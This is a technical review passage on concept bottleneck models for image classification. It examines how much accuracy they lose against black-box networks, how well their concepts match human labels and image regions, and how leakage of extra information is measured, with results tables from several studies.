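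Rudin's strongest cases involve tables with meaningful columns, such as age. A photograph has only pixels, and Rudin agrees that deep networks have a large advantage there. Rudin's computer vision example is a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of training photographs, such as a typical sparrow's head. It was about as accurate as the black box its designers derived it from. But it explains its classifications by resemblance, so we can't infer from this result how much accuracy a model loses by using a list of named concepts.

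Fazelpour argues that giving up some model accuracy can make decisions more accurate and also advance the values that interpretability is meant to serve. In Lipton's pneumonia example, a model that ignored the misleading effect of asthma would match the hospital's records less well but be safer to use.

### Where a bottleneck loses accuracy

A concept bottleneck model can lose accuracy because its list of concepts is incomplete, its label predictor is too simple, or it mispredicts the concepts.

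Missing concepts limit accuracy, and more training can't remove that limit. Suppose there are eight equally likely classes and two binary concepts, and every member of a class has the same concept values. The two concepts have only four possible combinations, and the label predictor can do no better than always predict one class for each, so it can get at most four of the eight classes right. Even with perfect concept values, its accuracy can't exceed 50%. Adding a third concept that distinguished between classes with the same combination would raise the limit to 100%.

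A label predictor can be too simple to compute the answer even when the concepts determine it. For example, a linear layer can't compute XOR. Forcing the predictor to use fewer concepts can also lower accuracy. When De Santis and colleagues limited Oikarinen and colleagues' design to an NCC of 5 on CUB, its accuracy was 58.1%, compared with an average of 71.1% over limits from 5 to 30.

The longer the list of concepts, the more likely a model is to get at least one wrong. Koh and colleagues' models got about 3% of the bird concepts wrong. If these errors were independent, all 112 concepts would be right for only 0.97¹¹², or about 3%, of photographs. The models still named the right species at least three times out of four, so their label predictors must tolerate many concept errors.

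A researcher can separate these losses by also testing predictors that receive the true concepts. The gap between the black box and the concept bottleneck model is the sum of three differences:

- the black box's accuracy minus that of the best possible predictor given the true concepts (missing concepts);
- the accuracy of that best predictor minus that of the chosen type of label predictor, also given the true concepts (too simple a label predictor);
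- the accuracy of the chosen type given the true concepts minus its accuracy given the predicted ones (mispredicted concepts).

Any of these except the middle one can be negative. On CUB, for example, the concept labels describe the species, so they can contain more information about it than a blurry photograph.

### Three datasets, six models

In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) trained three hard and three soft concept bottleneck models on three image datasets. These models and the black box all used a ResNet50 image network. The table gives the range of accuracy on the final label.

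| Dataset | Concepts per class | Hard models | Soft models | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.56 | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| PartImageNet | 0.25 | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |
| Pascal-Part | 4 | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |

There is almost no gap on CUB, partly because CUB's concepts identify the species so well, and perhaps also because of the choice of black box. Koh and colleagues used a different network as their black box, and it classified 82.5% of test photographs correctly, well above every model in this table.

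PartImageNet labels the parts of objects, with 40 concepts for 158 classes. Many classes share the same parts, so a list of heads, feet and tails can't separate two breeds of dog. A predictor that Alshami and colleagues trained on the true concepts reached only about 12% accuracy. If all the classes were equally common and each had a fixed set of parts, this would mean that the concepts sort the 158 classes into only about 19 distinguishable groups. The hard models got 98% of the concepts right but reached only 9% to 10% accuracy on the classes, close to the 12% reached with the true concepts. The black box is about 67 percentage points more accurate than the hard models, and about 65 of those points come from information that the true concepts leave out.

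The soft models did about 60 points better than the predictor that had the true concepts. Their soft scores must carry information about the class that the true concepts lack, since merely replacing true values with faulty ones should lower accuracy. In the toy case, if two classes share the same concept values, the concept predictor might give "tail" a score of 0.9 for one class and 0.7 for the other. A reader sees a tail both times, but the label predictor can use the difference to tell the classes apart.

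Some of that information may be harmless or even reasonable. A score might reflect how long the tail is, but the list has no concept for tail length, so the reader doesn't learn that it affected the answer. Most of the soft models' accuracy on PartImageNet depends on something that the presence or absence of the named concepts doesn't explain.

Pascal-Part has four concepts for every class, but the hard models still trail by 19 to 37 points. Two of these models are variants of the same design and use the same concepts. Both predicted 96% of the concepts correctly, but one reached 70% accuracy on the final label and the other 52%. Missing concepts can't explain that difference, and Alshami and colleagues report that hard models are often difficult to optimise.

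High concept accuracy was not necessary for high task accuracy either. The soft model with the best task accuracy on both CUB and Pascal-Part predicted only 72% of the concepts correctly on CUB and 77% on Pascal-Part, while the other five models predicted at least 95% correctly.

### The claim to have gone beyond the trade-off

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues claim in the full title of their 2022 paper that concept embedding models go "Beyond the Accuracy-Explainability Trade-Off". These models represent each concept with a vector, which can hold more information than a single score. To support the claim, they plot task accuracy against a new measure, the concept alignment score.

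To compute the score for a concept such as "white wings", they collect the vectors that the model produces for it across the test photographs and sort them into clusters of similar vectors. They then check whether the photographs in each cluster have the same true label for the concept. The homogeneity of the clusters is

h = 1 − H(concept | cluster) / H(concept),

where H(concept) is the entropy of the true labels and H(concept | cluster) is the entropy that remains for someone who knows the cluster. If half the birds have white wings and there are two equal clusters, one with 90% white-winged birds and the other with 10%, the remaining entropy is about 0.47 bits and h is about 0.53. The concept alignment score is the average of h over all concepts and over many numbers of clusters, from two up to the number of test photographs.

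The table shows the results for CUB and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. For CelebA, the researchers defined 256 classes using eight yes-or-no attributes but gave the models only six of those attributes as concepts.

| Model | CUB accuracy | CUB alignment | CelebA accuracy | CelebA alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 73.4% | 82.1 | 26.8% | 71.7 |
| Hard concepts | 67.1% | 81.2 | 24.2% | 74.5 |
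| Soft concepts | 73.0% | 80.8 | 25.1% | 75.6 |
| Hybrid (with unnamed numbers) | 70.7% | 83.2 | 30.2% | 77.5 |
| Concept embeddings | 77.1% | 86.1 | 30.6% | 79.5 |

Concept embeddings come first in every column. The results support the claim about accuracy, since the model matched or beat a black box of the same capacity on these datasets. The claim about explainability is harder to support. On CUB, a black box trained without concept labels scored slightly higher for alignment than the models with hard and soft concepts. If alignment measured explainability, the black box would be both more accurate and more explainable than a standard concept bottleneck model on CUB.

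Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that this happens because some CUB concepts occur only in particular species, so clusters of similar species also have similar concept labels. Because CUB's labels are the same for every bird of a species, even a vector that recorded only the species, and nothing about wings, would get a perfect homogeneity score once there were enough clusters to separate the species. The score also rises automatically with the number of clusters. When each photograph has its own cluster, h is 1 for any model.

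The score does not penalise a vector for carrying extra information. The researchers found that the "white wings" vectors for birds of the same species lay close together. They also trained a model on only 28 of the 112 concepts and found that a simple linear classifier could predict the other 84 from its vectors with 94.3% accuracy. They take this as a sign that the vectors are interpretable. It also means that the vectors for the 28 concepts contain a lot of information about the other 84, which a reader of the 28 names would not expect.

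Finally, the alignment score doesn't take the label predictor into account. On CUB, the explanation is a list of 112 probabilities, but the label predictor receives a vector of 16 numbers for each concept, or 1,792 numbers in total, and has 358,400 weights. The reader can no longer look at a single weight to see how much "white wings" counted towards a species. Concept embeddings improve accuracy and keep the concept predictions accurate, but the alignment score can't show that they do so without reducing explainability.

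### Concepts from the black box itself

If missing concepts cause much of the loss in accuracy, a better concept list should reduce it. De Santis and colleagues take the list from a black box that has already learned the task. They train a sparse autoencoder on the black box's internal features, as Rao and colleagues did with CLIP. GPT-4.1 then names each candidate concept from ten images that activate it and ten that don't, with instructions not to use class names. It also marks the concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images. De Santis and colleagues use these labels to train an ordinary sequential model with a sparse linear label predictor.

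The next table compares accuracy at an NCC of 5 on CUB, ISIC2018 (images of skin lesions in seven classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes). The earlier designs are those of Oikarinen and colleagues and of Rao and colleagues, plus a version of VLG-CBM with every concept marked on all images. That version needed too many resources to run on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Black box | De Santis and colleagues | Best earlier design |
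|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| ISIC2018 | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

The new list more than halves the gap on all three datasets, from 7.6 to 3.0 points on CUB, from 14.8 to 6.6 on ISIC2018 and from 14.0 to 4.0 on ImageNet. Allowing longer explanations narrows it further, to an average of 2.5 points on CUB and ImageNet and 3.9 on ISIC2018 over NCC limits from 5 to 30. A trade-off remains, as De Santis acknowledged in MIT News' *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions*: "Black-box models that are not interpretable still outperform ours."

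The concept names are less certain than the accuracies. De Santis and colleagues call a concept name only a hypothesis about what the autoencoder has found, so they train a new concept predictor on GPT-4.1's labels instead of using the autoencoder directly. In their check, GPT-4.1 agreed with 69.5% of CUB's human labels when it labelled 25 images at a time, and with 74.0% when it labelled one at a time. Some of the disagreement is due to noise in the human labels.

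They also repeated the random-word test on their own design. With an NCC between 3 and 5, the real concepts gave higher accuracy than random words. At 10 or more, random words did about as well, so the high accuracy of the longer explanations is not evidence that the concepts in them match their names.

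## Whether a concept means what its name says

Accuracy on the final answer doesn't measure whether the concept names are right, so researchers check them separately. The usual check, concept fidelity, compares the concept scores with human labels. A score can match the labels but depend on the wrong part of the image, so researchers also test grounding, which is whether the score depends on the part that shows the concept.

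### Counting right and wrong concepts

Suppose a CUB photograph shows 30 of the 312 attributes. A model marks 10 attributes as present, and 5 of those marks are right.

- Concept accuracy is the share of all 312 judgements that are right. The model marks 5 absent attributes as present and misses 25 present ones, so its accuracy is 282/312, or 90.4%.
- Precision is the share of the marked attributes that are really present: 5/10, or 50%.
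- Recall is the share of the present attributes that the model marks: 5/30, or 17%.

A predictor that always answers "absent" detects nothing, but it is also wrong about only 30 attributes, so its accuracy is also 90.4%. Compared with this predictor, a model removes one error each time it correctly marks an attribute as present and adds one each time it does so wrongly, so it is more accurate only if more than half of its marks are right. A model with a precision of 40% therefore has lower concept accuracy than the predictor that always answers "absent".

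These three measures depend on the cut-off above which a score counts as "present", but a fourth, AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not. AUC is the probability that a random photograph with a concept gets a higher score for it than a random photograph without it. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, however rare the concept is.

Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, computed these measures on CUB using the labels of each photograph, not the majority vote for its species. Their models switch on only a few concepts per photograph. The concept scores come from either a linear layer trained on the human labels or CLIP's measure of how close the photograph is to the attribute's name. The table compares these two sources for one way of choosing which concepts to switch on.

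| Source of concept scores | Size of CLIP | Species accuracy | Concept accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Smaller | 69.6% | 90.1% | 0.53 |
| CLIP similarity | Smaller | 69.7% | 87.2% | 0.20 |
| Human labels | Larger | 77.5% | 90.2% | 0.54 |
| CLIP similarity | Larger | 76.4% | 87.1% | 0.18 |

With the smaller CLIP, the two models name species equally well, and their concept accuracies are only three points apart. But about half of the concepts in one model's explanations are correct, and only a fifth in the other's. Choosing attributes at random would give a precision of about 0.10. Another model based on CLIP similarity had a concept accuracy of 88.2% but a precision of only 0.18.

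Panousis and Marcos prefer precision to recall because a short explanation has to leave some true concepts out. But a model could score close to 1 on precision by listing a single attribute per photograph that is almost certain to be correct. They therefore combine precision with sparsity and species accuracy in one score, also called Clarity.

### Right species, wrong concepts

On the bird dataset CUB, the AUC of CLIP's concept scores was 0.540 for the smaller version and 0.565 for the larger, both close to chance. The layers trained on human labels reached 0.88 and 0.86. Yet Panousis and Marcos's most accurate bird model, which classified species with 83.2% accuracy, used CLIP's near-random concept scores. CLIP did better on SUN, a scene dataset with 102 attributes, where its AUC was about 0.74.

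This is possible because the scores can preserve information about the photograph even when their names are wrong. Each concept score is a weighted sum of the numbers in CLIP's vector for the photograph. Suppose the vector has only two numbers, a and b, and the scores are

"red belly" = 2a + b and "hooked beak" = a − b.

Adding the two scores gives 3a, and subtracting twice the second from the first gives 3b. A linear label predictor can therefore recover a and b and use them to predict the species, even if neither score is related to bellies or beaks.

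Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a general version for concepts with random weights. Let d be the length of the vector, k the number of concepts and w the weights of a linear classifier that works directly on the vector. A linear label predictor that sees only the k concept scores can copy this classifier with an expected squared error of at most

λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖²,

where λ_max is the largest variance of the vectors in any direction. The error is zero once there are at least d concepts. CUB's 312 attributes are fewer than the 768 numbers in the larger CLIP's vectors, and reduce the bound by only 41%. But Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that fewer concepts can be enough. If the vectors all lie in a subspace with m dimensions, m random concepts can preserve everything in them.

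In Panousis and Marcos's models, which concepts are switched on can also carry information. Training sets the switches to help identify the species, not to match the human labels. One of the models switches on about six of 312 concepts per photograph, which allows about 1.2 trillion combinations. A label predictor has to distinguish only 200 species, so it could learn a good deal from which concepts are on, regardless of their names.

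### Sheep in pain

Concept accuracy can also make a model look worse than it is. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán, 2026) trained a concept bottleneck model to grade pain in sheep from photographs of their faces. The model assigns each visible ear, eye and nose a state from a clinical scale, such as "ear rotated". A linear layer then uses the scores for eight such states to choose one of three pain levels.

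The model identified the right state for 80.1% of the regions. Always choosing the most common state for each type of region would have been right for 86.9% of them.

| State | Share of that type of region | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ear flat | 87.0% | 97.5% |
| Ear rotated | 9.1% | 52.5% |
| Ear flipped | 3.9% | 32.4% |
| Eye open | 85.8% | 97.5% |
| Eye partly closed | 14.2% | 58.7% |
| Nose shallow U | 89.2% | 24.3% |
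| Nose shallow V | 10.5% | 37.1% |
| Nose extended V | 0.3% | 0% |

The rare states are the ones that indicate pain. The model found between 32% and 59% of the occurrences of each, excluding the extended V, which occurred only once. It misses many signs of pain, but the predictor with the higher concept accuracy would miss all of them. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán therefore recommend comparing the recall for each concept with how common it is.

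The paper's counts suggest that the low overall figure comes from the noses. For noses, the model was right about 26% of the time, compared with 89% for always naming the most common state. For ears and eyes together, it was right about 91% of the time, compared with 86% for always naming the most common state. The paper instead attributes the low figure to a trade-off in which the model gives up some accuracy on common states to detect rare ones.

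The results for noses also show how a misnamed concept can help a prediction. On the scale, an extended V means a very tense muzzle. In twelve test images, the model assigned it to six of eleven noses, though people had labelled them all as relaxed, and counted it as evidence that the sheep was not in pain. The score apparently reflected something common in pain-free sheep.

Despite its faults, concept accuracy did reveal a failure that the pain grades did not show. When Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán trained the model without the concept labels, concept accuracy fell from 80.1% to 10.9%, but the pain grades were about as good as before. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.528 without the labels and 0.524 with them.

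### Where the evidence is in the picture

Early tests of grounding used saliency maps, which mark how much each pixel affected a score. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found that, under both joint and independent training, the maps for wing pattern covered the whole bird and the maps for leg colour missed the leg. They suspected that the saliency methods might be unsuited to the task. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023), the maps often marked the bird's eye as relevant, and concepts with similar predicted values often had similar maps.

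The Energy Pointing Game turns such a map into a number. For one concept and one photograph, let A⁺ be the positive relevance of each pixel, and let M be 1 for pixels inside the region that shows the concept and 0 elsewhere. The score is

EPG = Σ(M × A⁺) / Σ A⁺,

with both sums taken over all pixels. If 40% of the positive relevance for "striped wing" falls on the wing, the score is 0.40.

Alshami and colleagues calculated this score for their six models using three attribution methods, which assign relevance to pixels in different ways. The table gives the range across the models.

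| Attribution method | CUB | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.26–0.40 | 0.11–0.17 | 0.06–0.07 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.53–0.68 | 0.20–0.23 | 0.08–0.10 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.22–0.29 | 0.11–0.12 | 0.05–0.06 |

They conclude that grounding is weak even in models with high concept accuracy, but the scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. A map that spread relevance evenly over the photograph would score the fraction of the photograph that the part covers. A score of 0.06 could be no better than an even spread for one part and several times better for a smaller one. The scores are also hard to compare across datasets, since the parts in Pascal-Part are smaller than those in CUB.

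The scores depend heavily on the attribution method. On CUB, Guided Grad-CAM roughly doubles them, so the same model can seem to put less than half or more than half of its relevance in the right place. The ranking of the models changes too. One model comes last on CUB with Grad-CAM but ties for first with Input×Gradient. A rank correlation is 1 when two methods put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The correlation between Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient was −0.03 on CUB, 0.54 on PartImageNet and −0.37 on Pascal-Part. With only six models, these correlations are imprecise, but they give little reason to call one model better grounded than another from a single method.

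Alshami and colleagues also measure semantic coherence, which is how similar the highlighted regions for a concept look across photographs. Measuring it doesn't require anyone to mark the correct regions, but a model that highlighted the whole bird every time could be coherent without being grounded.

### A blue jay with a yellow crown

A more direct test is to change a concept in the picture and check whether the model's score for that concept changes too. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) provides 38,400 synthetic pictures of 33 CUB species for this, each with one attribute swapped, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown instead of a blue one.

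Image generators tend to draw an ordinary blue jay when prompted for one with a yellow crown. Bader and colleagues generated two pictures together, one of the blue jay and one of a bird that could easily have a yellow crown. Both started from the same random noise, which the generator removes step by step. At each step, they averaged the two pictures' updates wherever these were similar. They loosened this link towards the end so that the pictures could diverge, then discarded the second picture. A vision-language model filtered the results, and people checked samples.

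The test has two scores. S⁺ is the share of pictures in which the model detects the new attribute, and S⁻ is the share in which it correctly predicts that the old one is absent. Each is misleading alone, since a model that always predicts "absent" gets 0% on S⁺ and 100% on S⁻. Instead of S⁻, the table reports 100% − S⁻, the share of pictures in which the model still predicts the old attribute.

| Who or what labelled the pictures | New attribute predicted | Removed attribute predicted |
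|---|---|---|
| People | 94.0% | 3.2% |
| Independent CBM | 40.8% | 48.4% |
| Joint CBM | 34.3% | 46.0% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 12.8% |
| CBM with a separate network per concept | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Alshami and colleagues' six models | 28–34% | 39–50% |

The independent and joint models got about 97% of the concepts right on ordinary CUB photographs. But when an attribute in the picture had been replaced, they predicted the removed attribute more often than the one shown, and so did all six of Alshami and colleagues' models. This suggests that the models recognise the species and fill in its usual attributes.

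The model with a separate network per concept had a concept accuracy of 79.4% on CUB but predicted almost nothing on the synthetic pictures. The concept embedding model did best in Bader and colleagues' test. But Alshami and colleagues' version of it predicted the new attribute in only 32.6% of pictures and the removed attribute in 47.7%, so the design's advantage may depend on how the model is trained.

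The training data included no blue jays without a blue crown, so the models had no examples from which to learn to distinguish the crown from the species. This is a better explanation than the artificial look of the pictures for why most of the models favoured the attribute that had been there before. Artificial pictures might confuse a network trained on photographs, but general confusion would not explain a preference for the earlier attribute.

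Bader and colleagues also had CLIP and similar vision-language models choose one attribute from each group, such as crown colours. The models picked the new attribute in 39% to 47% of pictures, compared with 9.3% for random choice. CLIP can therefore recognise some bird attributes, despite its near-chance AUC on CUB. This test may have been easier, though, because Bader and colleagues kept only attributes that another vision-language model could identify reliably.

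### When the labels are wrong or missing

Concept accuracy, precision and recall depend on the labels being right. Bader and colleagues checked 17 attributes in CUB and found that when the majority vote assigned an attribute to a species, the crowdworker's label for the individual photograph agreed only 57.5% of the time. Some labels in other datasets, such as "scary" and "stressful" in SUN, are matters of opinion.

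Such noise affects Panousis and Marcos's precision figures. If a crdworker overlooked a grey breast, a model that detects it is marked wrong, so a precision of 0.54 may be an underestimate. Noise could also exaggerate the gap with CLIP, because the other models learned from the same crowd's labels and may have learned its labelling habits. Noise probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because CLIP's AUC was so close to chance.

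Noisy labels also make the models less accurate. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), corrupting 10% of the labels in CUB cut species accuracy by 16.6%, and corrupting 30% cut it by 51%. Corrupting only the concept labels reduced accuracy almost as much as corrupting both the concept and species labels.

In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) argue that poor grounding comes from poor labels, not from the design of the models. They made 10,000 synthetic pictures, each showing three playing cards. The cards were the concepts, and the type of poker hand was the answer. The labels were always right, and the cards appeared in many combinations. For most concepts, 70% to 80% of the positive relevance on the three cards fell on the correct one, compared with a third if it had been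 spread evenly.

They then gave every type of hand a fixed set of cards, much as CUB gives every species a fixed set of attributes. Most of the concepts lost their grounding. The two, three and four of hearts always appeared together, so the model had no way to learn which was which. But the four of clubs appeared in two different hands, and its relevance still fell on the right card. These results show that a concept bottleneck model can be well grounded, at least when the concepts are as distinct as playing cards. They also suggest that some of the failures on CUB are due to its labels.

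Synthetic data avoids the problem of missing labels, because whoever generates a picture knows what is in it. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) provides synthetic benchmarks in which researchers know the rule linking concepts to labels and can change one factor at a time. It warns that the tasks are simpler than real ones and that its results may overestimate performance on real data.

Most real datasets have no concept labels, so many researchers have another model supply them. In VLG-CBM, an object detector draws a box around each concept it finds, and Srivastava and colleagues drop any concept that never gets a box. This removes concepts that nobody could see in a photograph, such as "loud music", which an earlier model had used. But the detector's mistakes become part of the labels the model is measured against. Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that random mistakes can cancel out in training,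 while consistent ones teach the model the wrong concept. For example, if the labels always pair "sky" with "clouds", a model can learn to do the same and still match the labels perfectly.

The other common solution is to learn the concepts from a separate, labelled collection of images and apply them to the new task. A concept may look different in the new images, so Schmalwasser and colleagues derive an upper limit on the concept error there. The limit is the error on the labelled collection, plus half of a measure of how different the two sets of images are, plus terms that they treat as constant or negligible. They estimate this difference by training a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart. The more easily it can do so, the higher the limit. This method requires no concept labels for the new task, but because it gives only an upper limit, the concept scores could still be accurate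 on images that look very different from the labelled ones.

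## Measuring leakage, the extra information that concepts carry

A concept score can match its label on every photograph and still carry information that its name doesn't suggest. Suppose a model has one concept and predicts a yes-or-no label. Both values of the label are equally common, and the concept agrees with the label 75% of the time. The concept predictor gives these scores:

| True concept | True label | Score | Share of cases |
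|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 1 | 0.9 | 37.5% |
| Present | 0 | 0.8 | 12.5% |
| Absent | 1 | 0.2 | 12.5% |
| Absent | 0 | 0.1 | 37.5% |

Scores above 0.5 always mean that the concept is present, so concept accuracy is 100%. But the exact score also reveals the label. A reader interprets 0.8 as fairly high confidence that the concept is present, while the label predictor can use it to predict a label of 0. The score allows 100% accuracy on the label, compared with 75% for the true concept. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would remove the extra information.

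A linear label predictor can't use this score alone, because no cut-off separates 0.9 and 0.2 from 0.8 and 0.1. A small neural network can separate them, and so can a linear layer if a second score indicates whether the concept is present. The linear layer subtracts 0.7 whenever the concept is present, which leaves 0.2 for one label and 0.1 for the other.

### How training produces leakage

Joint training favors such a code. The usual concept loss for one example is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct value. If every score were exactly 0 or 1, the concept loss would be 0, but 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the label would remain, so the label loss would be 0.56 in natural-log units. With the scores in the table, the average concept loss is 0.13 and the label loss can fall to 0. At λ = 1, the leaking scores therefore give a lower total loss.

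Raising λ to 5 makes the leaky scores worse than the clean ones, with a loss of 0.67 against 0.56. But the same code written as 0.99, 0.98, 0.02 and 0.01 gives a loss of only 0.06. A higher λ doesn't rule out leakage, but it makes leakage harder to learn because the differences between scores have to be smaller.

Parisini and colleagues found similar patterns in trained models. In one synthetic task, the label was 1 if at least one of two concepts was present. A soft model trained with λ = 1 had almost the same concept accuracy as a hard one, but its scores for the first concept also varied with the second concept and the label. With λ = 0.01, the distribution of these scores was closer to that of the label than to that of the first concept.

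They also give a hypothetical example from medicine, in which a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of these concepts records. During training, the model may learn to encode signs of spread in its score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the information about spread too. Espinosa Zarlenga disputes that leakage is always harmful.

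Leakage can occur even when the label has no influence on the concept predictor. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) recounts how Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated this under sequential training, with a model that had to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using concepts for only two of the ten digits. If the two concepts were "is a 3" and "is a 4" and all digits were equally common, a model that knew only the true concepts could get at most 60% right: the 3s, the 4s and half of the rest. Soft scores allow higher accuracy because they also reflect how much other digits look like a 3 or a 4. A 9 may look more like a 4 than a 6 does, so the label predictor can learn that a slightly raised score for "is a 4" suggests a 9 rather than a 6.

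Rounding doesn't always prevent leakage either. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* that Mahinpei and colleagues also found leakage with hard concepts, though less than with soft ones. If a concept predictor wrongly reports black wings mostly for one species, a label predictor can learn to use those mistakes to help identify the species. Parisini and colleagues treat hard models as free of leakage because, under independent training, the label predictor never adapts to such mistakes.

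### What the bottleneck leaves open

In information theory, a representation is sufficient for a quantity if it keeps all the available information about that quantity, and minimal if it keeps nothing else. The concept loss encourages sufficient scores, but standard training doesn't require them to be minimal. Although the bottleneck limits how many numbers reach the label predictor, a single real number can hold a lot of information.

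Almudévar and colleagues (2025) argue that predicting concepts accurately therefore doesn't make the concept layer an effective bottleneck. They add a penalty to the training loss that pushes each score to keep only information about its own concept. The aim is I(ĉᵢ; x | cᵢ) = 0, where ĉᵢ is the predicted score for concept i, cᵢ is its true value and x is the photograph. Anyone who knew the true concept would then learn nothing more about the photograph from the score. The scores in the opening example carry 0.81 bits of this extra information.

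The target is strict because a score that met it exactly could not reflect uncertainty about the concept. For example, scores of 0.55 for a half-hidden wing and 0.99 for a clearly visible one carry information about the photograph beyond whether the wing is black.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) uses a different penalty, which reduces the information that the concept layer holds about the input while preserving what it holds about the label. This should remove irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the sky. But leaked information about the label helps predict the label, so this objective alone doesn't specifically target it.

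### Two leakage scores

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing the information in the predicted concepts with the information in the true ones. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)),

where y is the label, I is mutual information and H is entropy. In the opening example, the score carries the full bit of information about the label and the true concept carries 0.19 bits, so the CTL is about 0.81. The CTL of a model is the average over its concepts.

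The interconcept leakage score (ICL) measures whether two predicted concepts reveal more about each other than the true ones do:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

Suppose "black wings" and "large body" are unrelated, and each is present in half the birds. The score for "large body" is 0 or 1, but the score for "black wings" takes four values, one for each combination of the two concepts. The "large body" score has an entropy of 1 bit, the "black wings" score has an entropy of 2 bits, and they share 1 bit, so the ICL is 1/√2, or about 0.71. A model can benefit from this overlap, because one score can compensate for an error in another.

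Parisini and colleagues estimate these quantities from data with the Kraskov–Stögbauer–Grassberger estimator, which uses the distances between each data point and its nearest neighbours. They say that one model leaks more than another if both its scores are clearly higher, or if one is clearly higher and the other is about the same. If one score is higher and the other lower, they draw no conclusion.

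*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the same two measures but divides both terms of the ICL by the entropies of the predicted concepts. If "black wings" and "large body" agreed 75% of the time in the example above, the original formula would give 0.55 and this version 0.60. Researchers therefore can't compare ICL values across papers without checking which formula each paper uses.

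A bad concept can also have a CTL of 0. Suppose the score for "black wings" is based on some other clue instead of the wings, and that clue agrees with the label 75% of the time, just as the true concept does. The score then carries exactly as much information about the label as the true concept, so its CTL is 0. If the clue and the wings are otherwise unrelated, the score matches the true concept in only 62.5% of cases, so measuring concept accuracy would reveal the problem.

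### The older impurity scores

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had proposed two other measures in 2023. For the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS), a researcher trains a small neural network for each pair of concepts to predict the true value of concept j from the predicted score for concept i. The AUC of each network goes into a table, π(ĉ, c). A second table, π(c, c), holds the corresponding results when the networks start from the true concepts. With k concepts, the score is

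OIS = (2/k) × ‖π(ĉ, c) − π(c, c)‖,

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

Parisini and colleagues found several faults in the OIS. It has no term for information about the label, which they consider the main form of leakage. It was well above zero for hard models, which by their definition don't leak, and about as high as for some models that leaked a lot. It also varied widely between measurements of the same model, because each measurement involves training new networks.

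The formula helps explain the high values for hard models. It squares the differences, so a score that reveals too little about another concept raises the OIS as much as one that reveals too much. Random variation between the networks also adds to the total instead of cancelling out.

The Niche Impurity Score (NIS) tests whether a group of predicted concepts together reveals a concept outside the group. This could detect information that no single score contains. But Parisini and colleagues found that the NIS was very high for hard models and tended to fall as leakage rose, the opposite of what a measure of leakage should do.

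### Testing the scores against interventions

Parisini and colleagues checked their scores by replacing all of a model's predicted concepts with the true ones. This removes any leaked information, so a label predictor that relies on it should do badly. Their intervention score is the accuracy of a label predictor trained on the true concepts, minus the accuracy of the model's own label predictor when it receives the true concepts. By this test, a score of zero means that leakage has not reduced the label predictor's accuracy.

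The researchers first compared pairs of models that scored similarly on the usual measures. The TabularToy dataset is a small synthetic table, while dSprites and 3dshapes are datasets of computer-generated images of simple shapes.

| Dataset | Models | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Probabilities, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.000 |
| TabularToy | Logits, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 0.301 |
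| dSprites | Logits, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.000 |
| dSprites | Logits, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0.000 |
| 3dshapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0.674 |

The last model predicted every concept and label correctly, but its label accuracy fell to about 33% when it received the true concepts instead of its own scores. CTL and ICL identified the leakier model in all three pairs, but the OIS was too variable to do so.

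They then trained many more models with probabilities or logits and different values of λ and calculated how strongly each measure correlated with the intervention score. "Low" and "high" in the next table describe how much the true concepts reveal about one another. HAM10K is a collection of skin-lesion images with 18 concepts.

| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy, low | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
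| dSprites, low | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 3dshapes, low | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| TabularToy, high | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, high | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes, high | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
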